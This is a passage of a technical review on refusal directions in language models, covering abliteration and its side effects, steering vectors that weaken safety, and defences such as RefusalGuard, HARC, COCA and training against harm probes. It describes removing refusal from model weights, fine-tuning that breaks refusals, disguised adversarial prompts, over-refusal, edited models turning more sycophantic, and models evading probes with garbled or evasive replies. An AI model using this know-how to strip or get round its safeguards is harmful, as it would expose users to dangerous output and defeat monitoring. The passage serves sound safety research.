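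A concept that probes can read may account for little of the variance in a model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that on five of nine tasks, a direction separating true from false statements accounted for 0.5% to 1.1% of the variance, while the perpendicular direction with the most variance accounted for 28% to 43%. Reblitz-Richardson places OLMo-3's refusal direction in the lowest tenth by variance. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), deleting the smallest components of BERT's activations barely changed CKA, a common similarity measure, even where it reduced what a probe could read.

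This makes the reconciliation plausible for the activation experiment, though nobody has tested it on the same prompts and layers. One test would be to compute a harm direction from harmful questions and mathematics problems, then check whether that direction also separates toxic statements from harmless ones of the same form. The reconciliation does not explain the first two weight experiments, which measured behaviour directly.

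A direction with low variance may still be needed for general ability. Across six models, Quemy found that predicting text nearly as well as the intact model required 70% to 90% of the available dimensions. General ability therefore uses many low-variance directions, and a refusal direction could be among them.

### Cosines between refusal and ability

Comparing the refusal direction with directions for particular abilities is a more direct way to look for entanglement. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) reports that a raw refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-2B had a cosine of about −0.22 with the logic direction and +0.18 with the coding direction.

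Squaring these cosines shows that projecting out the refusal direction would remove about 5% of the logic direction's squared length and 3% of the coding direction's. Whether this small loss matters depends on how later layers use those directions.

Cosines of this size are probably not due to chance if the model's activations are spread across many dimensions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 between refusal and a persona direction in two models, while every comparison with a random direction stayed below 0.05 in absolute value. However, random directions can easily have cosines this large at the last template token.

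Even a cosine well above chance may come from the prompts instead of the model. Suppose that 20% of the harmful prompts ask for code, as requests about hacking often do, but only 2% of the harmless ones do. The difference in means then contains 0.18 of the coding vector. If that vector is perpendicular to the rest of the difference and equally long, the cosine with coding is 0.18/√(1 + 0.18²), or about 0.18. This overlap comes entirely from the mix of prompts, since the model's coding and refusal directions are perpendicular in this example. A negative cosine with logic could arise in the same way if the harmless prompts contained more reasoning problems.

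The choice of prompts could certainly produce such differences. Refusal directions from Joad and colleagues' 11 categories typically had cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another (angles of 53° to 66°), but separate samples from one category gave nearly the same direction. A larger sample of the same kinds of prompt would therefore reproduce an unwanted coding component instead of averaging it out.

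Lower test scores after an edit are also ambiguous. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) attributes a general decline on harmless reasoning tasks to partial entanglement, but a refusal direction that picked up reasoning from its prompts could cause the same decline. Researchers could test this by recomputing the direction from sets of refused and answered prompts with the same proportions of coding and reasoning tasks. If its cosine with the directions for general ability disappeared, that would suggest the overlap came from the original prompts. If the cosine persisted across several matched sets, that would be evidence of overlap in the model itself.

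## Side effects of removing the refusal direction on unrelated tasks

Cosines between directions can suggest which abilities an edit might damage, but finding out whether it does requires testing the edited model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran six standard benchmarks on all 13 of their models before and after removing the refusal direction. The table gives the percentage-point change in score for five of the models on three of the benchmarks.

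| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
| Yi 6B | −0.6 | −1.6 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |

Apart from TruthfulQA, most scores hardly changed, and the average drop was less than one point. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on a test of commonsense reasoning.

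TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 3.2 points on average. Some of these drops are small enough to be noise, but if removing the refusal direction had no effect, scores would fall in all 13 models only about once in 8,000 times.

One TruthfulQA question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this. The edited model called it "the eternal question" and suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Arditi and colleagues note that many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. Correcting a false premise is also a little like refusing, because the model does not answer the question as asked. The lower scores may therefore not reflect a loss of knowledge.

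*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports the same pattern. MMLU and two other benchmarks moved by at most one point, while TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points. The edit also reduced the share of summaries sanitised by leaving out crucial details of an offence, from 12.3% to 3.7%.

### What a stable score can hide

A benchmark score can stay the same while a model's answers change. Suppose a model has to predict whether a share price will go up or down, and its predictions are no better than chance. If prices rise half the time and the model says "up" with probability *b*, its expected accuracy is

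0.5*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*) = 0.5

This kind of benchmark measures skill but not a model's general leanings, such as optimism or caution. A model that outputs "up" 50% of the time gets the same score as one that outputs it 62% of the time, although the second is more optimistic.

Averaging over several benchmarks can hide changes too, because a gain on one cancels a loss on another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, avoided this by squaring the changes before averaging them:

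entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

They removed refusal from three small models and tested them on datasets covering reasoning, social behaviour, bias, honesty and moral judgement. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, so a researcher who tested only reasoning would have concluded that the edit was almost harmless. However, the edited models agreed with users more uncritically and did more to prolong conversations. Commonsense moral judgement got much worse in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B, which roughly matches what Reblitz-Richardson found with moral scenarios.

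### Stock predictions with nothing to refuse

Most of these behaviours are close enough to safety training that a change in them isn't surprising. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, chose a task that has no obvious connection with refusal. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.)

The models played the research director of an investment fund. For each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, they read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate, then predicted whether the share price would go up or down. They also stated their confidence from 0 to 1, chose a time horizon, listed risks, named an event that would change their prediction, and wrote one sentence criticising their own decision. The direction of weekly price movements is close to random, so a lasting difference between two models' predictions is more likely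 to reflect disposition than skill.

Fafuła compared the original and refusal-removed versions of two models, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each version made five predictions per company in each of 18 weeks, 21,600 in total. No version refused. The table shows 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Change in Gemma 4 | Change in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of "up" | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
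| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals. Both versions of each model received the same reports, so the market's rise over the 18 weeks can't explain the difference. The edited models were also more optimistic in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

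Predicting "up" more often did not improve forecasting skill, and no version beat buying and holding the shares. The edited Gemma earned more than the original in rising weeks and less in falling ones, as expected from a model that bets on "up" more often.

Stated confidence moved in opposite directions, although Gemma's average fell only very slightly. The change is clearer in the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or below, which rose from 16% to 30%. Even so, Gemma was no more likely to change its prediction when asked again, and all four versions were about equally consistent across the five repeats.

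The edited models could still follow instructions. All versions produced correctly formatted answers every time, and the edit did not change Qwen's scores on the other checks. After the edit, 85% of Gemma's answers included a specific price or level that would change its conclusion, down from 95%. A broad loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the change in optimism.

### How far the stock result goes

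The prediction about optimism was the only one of Fafuła's three main predictions that the data confirmed as planned. A prediction about very low confidence failed because almost no answer in any version had a confidence of 0.45 or less. Fafuła introduced the 0.60 cutoff after seeing the data. Fafuła also finalised the list of doubt words only after the run, so the vocabulary finding is exploratory. The result for the length of the self-criticism is exploratory too.

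Fafuła had to discard two earlier runs. In a pilot, the original and edited models had been compressed with different tools, and the edited one appeared to have lost its low-confidence answers. But with uncompressed models, the edited Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original. In the other run, the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the prompts token by token, then repeated the run with the correct template. Without that check, the study would have attributed any effect of the garbled instructions to the removal of refusal.

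The most important gap is that Fafuła did not test, as a control, versions of the models with a random direction removed. A third party had edited both models and has not fully published its method. The consistency of the shifts does not rule out damage, although Fafuła argues that damage would produce noise. For example, an edit that slightly favoured the word "up" would shift predictions the same way in every week and for every company. If arbitrary edits were equally likely to make a model more or less optimistic, two edited models would both become more optimistic one time in four. The two models' confidence also changed in opposite directions, as one would expect from two unrelated disturbances.

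Fafuła also argues that the edit couldn't have released opinions that refusal had suppressed, because the original models never refused. This doesn't quite follow, because an activation can have a moderate component along the refusal direction without causing a refusal, and that component might still make the model more cautious about a risky investment. Removing it would then increase optimism even if the model never refuses the task. To test this, one could measure the component on the stock prompts and check whether it predicts "down" answers in the original models.

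The experiment used one task, one language (Polish) and one role. The two edited models behaved differently from the originals on this task, which is unrelated to refusal. This doesn't show that removing the refusal direction generally makes models optimistic, or that removing some other direction would have left their optimism unchanged.

### Reporting an injected thought

An effect on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal state, has been tested with better controls. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. On control trials, they injected nothing.

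Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B greatly increased detection.

| Outcome | Original model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injected thought when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Also names the right concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injected thought when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

The control trials rule out the simplest explanation, that the edited model says "yes" to everything. The researchers also removed random directions of matched size in five models. In most settings, this left the gap between true and false reports no larger than in the original model. Removing the refusal direction widened the gap in all five, with peak gains ranging from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma.

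The random control used a simpler version of the edit than the main result did, so the two are not perfectly comparable. The five-model comparison measured each model's relative preference for "Yes" over "No" instead of its full replies, and its false-report rates are imprecise because it used only ten control trials per setting. Still, the effect in Gemma is much larger than these problems seem likely to produce.

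The researchers suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this habit suppresses correct reports. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, they fine-tuned the unedited models to prefer replies that affirm having internal states over replies that deny it. Detection of injected concepts increased in most of the models, while false reports stayed near zero. Removing refusal may therefore have revealed an existing ability instead of creating one. Features that normally promote the answer "No" also responded to injected concepts in much the same way before and after the edit, which suggests that the underlying mechanism was still there.

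### Disowning a harmful reply

On a different test of self-knowledge, removing refusal made models worse. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, wrote the opening words of a model's reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A model that recognises the interference should disown these replies more often than its normal ones. They measured this with

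recognition gap = share of normal replies claimed − share of altered replies claimed

In Qwen3-14B, the gap was 74 percentage points before the edit and close to zero after it. The gap also shrank to within 6 points of zero in the five other models that Nguyen and colleagues edited.

This result is harder to interpret because removing a random direction also closed part of the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3-14B, it closed about as much of the gap as removing the refusal direction did. The result was clearer in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap stayed close to its original value when random directions were removed, averaging 17.6 points across ten of them. Removing the refusal direction reduced it to 2.4. In every model, MMLU scores stayed within 2.1% of the original after either edit. A stable score on a general-knowledge benchmark therefore doesn't rule out generic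 damage, since removing a random direction can still impair a specific behaviour.

The same change could produce both introspection results, even though they seem to conflict. If removing refusal makes a model less likely to deny things, it will answer "yes" more often both when asked whether it detects a thought and when asked whether it meant a harmful reply. The first answer is correct if there is a thought to detect, but the second is wrong if someone else wrote the opening of the reply. In four of the six models that Nguyen and colleagues edited, the gap closed mainly because the model answered "yes" about more of the altered replies. In the other two, it closed because the model answered "yes" about fewer of its normal replies, which this explanation doesn't cover.

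A more agreeable model might also accept the false premise about UFOs, flatter users and predict that share prices will rise. Fafuła raises the possibility that the optimism about prices reflects general agreeableness. None of these studies tested whether one change explains all the effects. Researchers could test this with questions to which the agreeable answer is pessimistic, for example by having the user say that the price will surely fall.

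### Steering an unrelated trait can change refusal

If refusal shares directions with other traits, edits aimed at those traits should affect refusal too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They added steering vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then measured the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely.

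On plainly worded requests, this share usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With adversarial wording, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models safer.

The cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast the unsafe share rose as they increased the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5:

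safety effect = (unsafe share at 1.5 − unsafe share at −1.5) / 3

With one of the two kinds of adversarial wording, this effect had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the cosine in five of the six models. Vectors pointing away from refusal made the models less safe, and those pointing towards it made them safer. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, showed no such relationship (a correlation of 0.15).

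Even a small overlap with the refusal direction can affect safety. In Qwen2.5-32B, the fitted line predicts that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 with that direction raises the unsafe share by about 19 points per unit of strength, relative to a vector with no overlap. In the Qwen models, the overlap also affected harmless requests, with over-refusal falling when the vector pointed away from refusal and rising when it pointed towards it.

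To test whether the overlap causes the change in safety or only correlates with it, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each steering vector before adding it. This correction leaves the model's own refusal component unchanged. On average, it reduced the change in safety by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B and by 15% to 25% in the other models. In Qwen2.5-14B with one kind of adversarial wording, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Weaker steering probably doesn't explain the reduction, because the correction barely shortens the vector (one with a cosine of 0.3 to the refusal direction keeps 95% of its length).

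The overlap therefore contributes to the change in safety, but most of the change remains without it. This is surprising given how well the cosine predicted the effect. Vectors that overlap with this refusal direction may also tend to overlap with other directions that influence refusal, such as those in the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues. The cosine would then predict the combined effect of all these directions, while the correction removes only one. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may recreate the refusal component after the edit. Some of the remaining change may come from disturbing the activations at all, regardless of direction, which steering with random vectors of the same length would reveal.

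*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) presents a method that learns which direction to remove from the steering vector, instead of removing the refusal direction by default. Removing the learned direction preserves safety while keeping the vector's intended effect.

### Distinguishing side effects from generic damage

To attribute a change in behaviour to the removal of refusal, an experiment needs at least four controls.

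- **Random directions.** Researchers should repeat the edit with many of them. If the refusal direction were no different from ten random ones, it would still have the largest effect one time in eleven. With 19 random directions, this would happen one time in twenty.
- **Matched size.** Two directions of length 1 can remove very different amounts from an activation. If an activation has length 100 and spreads evenly over 3,584 dimensions, its component along a random direction is typically about 1.7. If its component along the refusal direction is 10, removing refusal changes the activation about six times as much. A fairer control removes a direction with an equally large component, such as one for an unrelated topic.
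- **Several strengths.** A specific side effect should appear while the model still writes coherently and does well on other tasks. If it appears only when everything else gets worse too, generic damage is the likelier explanation. The introspection researchers compared the models at a lower injection strength because the edited Gemma became incoherent at higher ones.
- **Identical prompts and software.** Both versions should receive the same tokens, run at the same numerical precision and use the same sampling settings. Comparing the tokens directly, as Fafuła did, is safer than assuming that the templates match.

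## Safety edits that use projection, and where they fail

Researchers have also used refusal and harm directions to protect models or to correct over-refusal. Some methods project a direction out. Others penalise changes inside a subspace, or train the model so that its activations have a larger or smaller component along a direction. All of them depend on finding the right subspace and on being able to change it while leaving the rest of the model mostly unaffected.

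### Correcting over-refusal one task at a time

Removing the general refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B suppresses justified refusals more than mistaken ones. Maskey and colleagues therefore compared this edit with a correction that operates only within the activations of chosen harmless tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis.

| Edit | Over-refusals | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
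| None | 55% | 65% |
| General refusal direction removed | 25% | 20% |
| Correction by task | 0% | 30% |

The general edit removed 0.67 points of over-refusal for each point of refusal it lost on harmful requests, and the per-task correction removed 1.57. The per-task correction is clearly better, but it still removed more than half of the model's justified refusals.

Whether a model refuses to work with the same kind of sensitive text can depend on the task. On a larger set of prompts, Llama refused 24% of harmless requests to pick out a passage's keywords, but only 1.6% of harmless requests to label its parts of speech. A direction averaged over all tasks can't capture such differences.

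The loss of justified refusals may have a similar cause. Some of the harmful prompts that Llama refused were also translation or sentiment tasks, so a correction for those tasks would affect these prompts too. Maskey and colleagues advise using such corrections only where a developer is already confident that the context is harmless. Their main comparison used 48 over-refusals from two tasks, with single runs and no random control.

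### Keeping fine-tuning out of the refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to stop later fine-tuning from weakening a chat model's refusals by protecting the refusal subspace during training. They freeze the chat model's weights and train small edits, each of which adds a vector δ to an activation. They also estimate a refusal subspace from the original model, using cones like those of Wollschläger and colleagues. If P is the projection onto that subspace, the training loss is

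loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖Pδ‖²

An edit with a component of 0.3 inside the refusal subspace and 0.4 outside it adds 0.09λ to the loss. The component outside adds nothing to the loss, so the model can use those directions to learn the new task. The projection here measures a change and doesn't remove anything from the activations.

As a stress test, Asif and Amiri trained models on ten harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 69–75% of requests in three safety benchmarks. With RefusalGuard, the rate was 0.9–2.0%. RefusalGuard also reduced accuracy, from 76% to 67% on school mathematics and from 70.5% to 64% on a reasoning test.

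The drawback was smaller when the training data were harmless. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama answered 34% to 39% of harmful requests with LoRA and 3.5% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Its mathematics accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the published results conflict. In a separate test of different values of λ, the rate of harmful answers fell from 41% with no penalty to 7% with the strongest one, and never came near 0.9%. On one benchmark, the protected Llama supposedly refused 99% of requests, yet 21% of its replies received the highest or near-highest harmfulness rating. Asif and Amiri also give no results for a penalty on a random subspace of the same size. Some of the advantage over LoRA may come from training edits to activations instead of weights, since the rate of harmful answers was already lower than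 LoRA's without the penalty (41%).

The LoRA-trained Llama answered most harmful requests but still scored about 0.89 out of 1 for showing awareness that a request was harmful. If this incidental measurement is reliable, training on ten harmful examples damaged refusal much more than harm recognition.

### Tying refusal to harm recognition

*HARC* links harm recognition and refusal instead of separating them. It fine-tunes the model so that the directions for both are active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones.

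Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction. Let p_ref be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The loss for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

and the loss for a harmless prompt is

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

This is a hinge loss, so a term stops contributing once its value passes a threshold. Suppose the margin *m* is 0.5. A harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, which resembles a missed refusal, has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only its refusal component. A harmless prompt with p_harm = −0.1 and p_ref = 0.3, which resembles an over-refusal, has a loss of 0.3, so training lowers its refusal component.

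The full method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model recognises the harm only while writing. It also trains the model to produce explicit refusals and keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. The researchers recompute the directions as the model changes.

| Model | Adversarial prompts that succeeded | XSTest prompts refused | Average ability score |
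|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, *HARC* | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

HARC cut the success rate of adversarial prompts 4.67-fold in Llama and 4.75-fold in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts achieved most of that reduction, but it made the models refuse far more harmless requests. HARC avoided this increase on XSTest, though Llama's over-refusal rate rose slightly on a second test, from 7.4% to 8.1%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the hinge loss, because ordinary fine-tuning lacked both that loss and the term that keeps predictions on harmless prompts stable.

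The hinge loss also doesn't make refusal depend on harm recognition, because it adds two terms that can each reach zero without the other. A model could learn to raise both components in response to a third feature, such as blunt wording.

If the training works, it also removes the cases researchers need to tell harm and refusal apart. The cosine similarity between the two directions rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in the layers after them. A harm probe trained on such a model may detect only the upcoming refusal.

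Further training on only about 160 harmful examples also broke the protection. The researchers attribute this to the method changing only a small part of the activation space.

### Naming the harm before refusing

COCA, short for concept concentration, changes the training data. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote the model replies to harmful prompts so that the model reasons about the request, names the harmful concepts in it, checks them, and then refuses. They hoped that training on these replies would gather the harm signal into a linear subspace, where simple edits can act on it.

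They then trained several kinds of activation edit on the original and the rewritten data, including LoFiT, which adds a learned vector to the output of selected attention heads. Training LoFiT on the rewritten data instead of the original lowered the average success rate of six kinds of adversarial prompt from 44.9% to 10.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 40.0% to 16.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's average score in mathematics and coding stayed about the same (43.6 and 44.3). Qwen's over-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 32.8% to 21.2%.

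However, the Llama model that COCA started from was weak. Yang and colleagues had trained it themselves from the base model, and its 44.9% was much worse than the result for Meta's own chat version. The six rates listed for Meta's version average 14.8%, although the published average is 17.7%. Most of COCA's remaining advantage came from requests disguised as coding tasks. On the other five kinds of request, Meta's version averaged 4.1% and the COCA model 5.4%.

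Yang and colleagues describe this as better erasure of harmful concepts, but the trained model names the harmful concept in its reply and refuses because of it. Erasing the concept would remove that reason to refuse. Their main evidence that the harm signal became more linear is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which can't establish linear guardedness. The results are better evidence that training a model to recognise harm explicitly makes its refusals more robust.

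The theoretical argument for COCA also fails as stated. The claim is that removing all information about a concept, including non-linear information, distorts the activations at least as much as replacing every activation with the average. But if an activation has two independent coordinates, one for harm and one for topic, setting the harm coordinate to its average removes everything about harm and leaves the topic untouched. Complete erasure is therefore possible in some cases, and how much it distorts the activations depends on how the model mixes the concept with other information.

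### Training against a harm probe

Developers can use a harm probe as a training signal instead of editing activations directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on two models that rarely refused: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism.

At each training step, the model writes replies and a probe assigns a harm score *z* to the activation at every reply token. Positive scores mean "harmful". The loss for a token is max(0, 1 + z), which pushes every score down to −1 or below. A second loss term limits changes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

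With a frozen probe, the loss reached zero, but the replies stayed harmful, averaging above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations for both harmful and harmless text across the probe's fixed boundary without closing the distance between them, so a new probe could still separate the two groups.

The researchers then updated the probes after every training step. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, and the harmfulness of the replies fell substantially. The researchers selected models that kept at least 95% of their original ability score.

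Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' replies to harmful prompts. Some replies gave the request a harmless meaning. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, Llama defined a "bomb" as an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and some were broken text, such as a numbered list with no entries.

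Disrupted text made up a large share of the replies, particularly in Mistral, so part of the drop in harmfulness came from the models failing to write coherent replies to harmful prompts. The probe loss penalises activations on the harmful side of a boundary but doesn't measure the quality of the reply, so garbled text can satisfy it. The general limits of projection don't explain this failure well. Garbling isn't inevitable, since a similar experiment with probes for dishonesty raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 with coherent replies.

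After training, new linear probes still detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. The researchers conclude that developers can train against probes without losing the ability to monitor a model. However, the AUROC was just as high after the failed training with frozen probes, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that a model behaves well. In one harmless dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which suggests that it partly responded to particular words.

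The trained models' harmless replies evidently didn't depend on a refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction after training changed their harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, while the same kind of edit raised the standard Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

### Non-linear readers

After linear erasure, classes have equal means but can still differ in variance and covariance. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives the smallest possible edit that makes these equal too, though this edit can make the concept easier to detect.

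In a one-dimensional example, class A takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and class B takes −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. Both means are 0, so the data are linearly guarded, but the variances are 1 and 5. If the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time, because −1 and 1 occur in both classes.

Quadratic erasure stretches class A and shrinks class B until both have a variance of 2.62. Class A then takes the values ±1.62, and class B takes ±0.72 and ±2.17. The means and variances now match, but the classes no longer share any values, so a flexible classifier can identify the class of every point. The edit scaled each point according to its label, which left information about the label in the data.

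Quirke and Belrose saw this happen with real images when they edited CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained several networks on the edited images. The table gives the description length, which is the sum of a network's errors as its training set grows. A higher number means the classes are harder to learn.

| Network | Original images | After linear erasure | After quadratic erasure |
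|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Quadratic erasure worked as intended for the simple feedforward network, but ConvNeXt learned the classes far more easily from the erased images than from the originals. In both ConvNeXt and Swin, the more sophisticated networks, the loss stayed high early in training, then dropped suddenly after about 16 passes through the data.

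Nobody has shown the same effect with harm in a language model, but this kind of eraser would have a more basic problem there. Its edit to the activation depends on whether the prompt is harmful, so it would need another harm classifier to run first.

Density matching avoids this problem by applying the same projection to every example. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* searches for a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes as similar as possible. In the one-dimensional example, a projection can only keep the coordinate, which leaves the classifier at 75%, or delete it along with all the other information it carries. More dimensions allow more choices, but matching whole distributions generally requires removing more than matching only their means.

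Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of activation edits on adversarial prompts to non-linearity, again based on a two-dimensional plot. But points that overlap in two dimensions may be linearly separable in thousands of dimensions. Frozen non-linear probes failed in the same way as linear ones, so non-linearity doesn't explain the failure of the frozen probes.

### Other layers and other tokens

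An edit at one layer and token doesn't stop the model from computing the concept again elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. When they scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, its loss rose to 2.5 times the original value. Scrubbing can therefore make a model much worse at predicting text when the model uses the concept, or something correlated with it, for other purposes.

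Refusal appears to be spread across many components in Llama, as it was in OLMo. Maskey and colleagues copied the output of single attention heads from prompts Llama had answered into prompts it had refused. The most effective heads reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals, and no head reversed any of 10 justified refusals.

This may explain some of the damage that RefusalGuard doesn't prevent. After 1,000 training steps, the refusal component in Llama had fallen to 90% of its original size with RefusalGuard's penalty and to 68% without it. The penalty is soft, so training can still make small changes inside the refusal subspace. Also, a change outside the subspace isn't penalized at the layer where it occurs, but later layers may turn it into a change in refusal.

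HARC trains on reply tokens because an edit confined to the prompt would miss a harm signal that appears only during the reply.

### Prompts unlike those used to fit the edit

Most of the failures above involve prompts unlike those used to make the edit. The general refusal direction comes from refusals of harmful requests, so removing it corrects over-refusal only where refusals of harmless requests overlap with those. The activation edits that Yang and colleagues trained on ordinary data show the same weakness. With LoFiT, Llama answered 2.5% of plainly worded harmful requests, but 44.9% of the adversarial prompts succeeded.

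HARC had trouble with one kind of adversarial prompt in particular. In Llama, the success rate of prompts that use persuasion fell from 65.5% to 1.0%, while that of requests disguised as coding tasks fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The disguised requests have almost no component along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction. The researchers argue that the hinge loss therefore produces almost no gradient for them. The mathematics doesn't support this, since the gradient of a cosine *p* with respect to an activation *x* has the size

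√(1 − p²) / ‖x‖

which is largest when *p* is 0. A likelier explanation is that the method never trained on such prompts, and that what it learned from other harmful requests didn't carry over. The researchers themselves suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions. That could help if the model represents the harm in them somewhere, but there would be nothing to amplify if it doesn't.

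The frozen probes became outdated in another way. The prompts stayed similar, but the model changed until its activations no longer matched those used to fit the probes. HARC avoids this by recomputing its directions during training. RefusalGuard keeps its original subspace fixed so that training can't redefine what the method is supposed to preserve.

### The cost of each added dimension

A larger subspace could cover more kinds of prompt, more token positions and more of the directions that affect refusal, but projecting it out would also tend to remove more unrelated signal. If activations spread evenly over *d* dimensions, projecting out *k* random dimensions removes on average *k*/*d* of the squared length of any unrelated signal. Under that assumption, projecting out five of 5,120 dimensions removes 0.1%. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the last template token effectively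 fill only 8 to 15 dimensions, so projecting out five there would remove between 33% and 63%.

The number of dimensions removed is only a rough guide to the damage, since removing random subspaces as large as the part-of-speech ones left LLaMA's loss unchanged. The directions an edit targets are likely to carry information the model uses, so removing them can do much more damage than you would expect from *k*/*d*.

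RefusalGuard causes a similar loss of performance on ordinary tasks, even though it doesn't delete anything, because its penalty discourages the model from using the protected directions to learn a new task. As λ rose from 0 to 0.5, Llama's average score on ordinary tasks fell from 78.1% to 74.9%. The results with ten harmful examples don't isolate this drop, since the LoRA models in that comparison used a different training method.

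A single edit to reduce over-refusal on every task would have to project out many task-specific directions at once, including directions that matter for justified refusals. Correcting each task separately limits the damage to justified refusals because each correction applies only to the task at hand, but this requires identifying the task correctly.
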